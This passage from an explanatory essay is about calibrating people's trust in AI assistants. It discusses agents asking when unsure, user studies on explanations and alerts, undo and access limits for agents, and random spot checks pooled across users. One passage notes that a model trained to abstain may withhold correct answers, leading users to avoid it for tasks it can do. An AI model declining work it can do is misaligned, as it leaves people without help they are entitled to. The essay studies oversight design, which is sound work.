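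Agents can also stop and ask when they are unsure, as Claude Code does more often on complex tasks. But users may take silence as a sign that the work is going well. Suppose an agent would fail at 10 tasks in 100 and asks a question on 8 of those 10. Only 2 failures come without warning, so a user can reasonably relax when the agent doesn't ask. If an update makes it ask on only 4 of the 10, then 6 failures come without warning, even though the agent is no less capable and interrupts the user less.

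Training a model to admit when it can't answer may also make it withhold correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) counts each withheld correct answer as a regression. Its method keeps the same model and lets it either give its original answer or decline, with a threshold set to limit how many correct answers are lost. Users of an assistant that declined too often would learn to avoid it for tasks it can do.

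### Explaining how the assistant works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who understand an assistant supervise it better. The study involved 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with it. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of them.

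The longer video improved understanding, with a median score of 6 out of 7 on a short quiz, compared with 5 for the shorter one. But the people who watched it wrote letters with more mistakes, accepting about 3.3 flawed suggestions per 300 words, compared with 1.8 in the other group. They also found the assistant somewhat easier to use, though that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared.

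Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. They also offer a simpler possibility, that people who understood the assistant better focused more on the content of the suggestions than on the spelling.

The evidence that explanations do harm is fairly weak. Two-thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. After the researchers allowed for this, the difference in flawed suggestions was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted after the longer explanation and 22% after the shorter one.

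The experiment is better evidence that an explanation doesn't automatically make people more careful. That isn't very surprising, because people can know that a language model continues the last sentence without knowing which suggestions will contain mistakes. A video that showed typical mistakes might have worked better. But some drivers forgot the limits of their cruise control, so users would probably still need reminders about failures they rarely see.

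People also didn't notice that they were being less careful. Both groups felt strongly in control of their letters, mainly because they could choose when to ask for suggestions and could reject or edit them. Those are good features, but feeling in control didn't stop people from letting mistakes through.

### Making mistakes less costly

A company can also reduce the harm that inaccurate trust does. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, more than half of the responses about what would make developers give agents more autonomy were requests for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what they are doing, or a way to undo their actions.

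Undoing is the easiest of these to include in the checking rule. In the first worked example, where the assistant was right 98% of the time on half its tasks and 70% on the rest, the user who expected 95% on everything lost 3.2 minutes per output, and the user who knew both rates lost 1.2. If an undo button cuts the time lost to a missed error from 20 minutes to 5, a 2-minute check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 40%. Neither user should then check anything, and both lose 0.8 minutes per output, so the first user no longer loses extra time by being wrong about the assistant's accuracy.

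An undo button helps only if someone notices the error in time. The developer can restore her database if a bad migration fails at once, but restoring it is much harder after customers have been adding orders for a week. Undo also can't take back a sent email or a leaked password. For actions like these, it makes more sense to limit the agent in advance, for example by letting it work on a copy of the database and giving it no access to real passwords.

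Limits also have drawbacks. An agent that can't reach the real database may miss a problem that occurs only there. If the agent has to ask permission at every limit, users may start approving requests without reading them, so fixed limits that don't trigger a request are safer where practical. A log of the agent's actions also helps, but developers who don't read the agent's code may not read the log either.

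When developers make errors easier to undo, users have less reason to check the assistant's work, so they may learn less about how reliable it is. This does little harm until they give it a task that can't be undone and have only a vague idea of how likely the assistant is to fail.

### Prompting people to check

People learn little about outputs they never check, so an assistant could occasionally pick one at random from the kinds of work a user has stopped reading and ask her whether it is right. One check a day would take about 2 minutes. The same check is far less useful on work she reads anyway.

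An experiment on alerts gives this some indirect support. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), 114 people looked for problems in a time-critical task, with an assistant that chose which alerts to give. It was most useful to people who knew about few of the problems beforehand. Those who already knew about most of them found 85.7% of problems with it and 82.4% with a baseline assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

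But the selective alerts didn't leave people with more accurate beliefs than the baseline did. Pointing out a problem may help a user deal with it without teaching her where to expect the next one. A spot check would probably work better if the assistant also showed her the results over time, such as "2 of the last 30 sets of tests you didn't read had errors".

A user who checks one output a day learns slowly, but a company could learn much faster by combining many users' results. If 1,000 people each check one random output a day, an error rate of 5% will produce about 50 reported errors. If an update raises the rate to 8%, the number will rise to about 80, far outside the usual daily variation. The company could then warn everyone within a day or two and, if it had enough checks of each kind of task, say which kinds were affected.

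These figures assume that people check properly. If they click "looks fine" just to dismiss the prompt, the company will collect false evidence that its assistant is reliable, and may pass it on to users. Errors that a quick look would miss, such as most security holes, would also go unreported. Companies could test for careless answers by sometimes asking about an output they know is wrong, as long as they tell the user afterwards.
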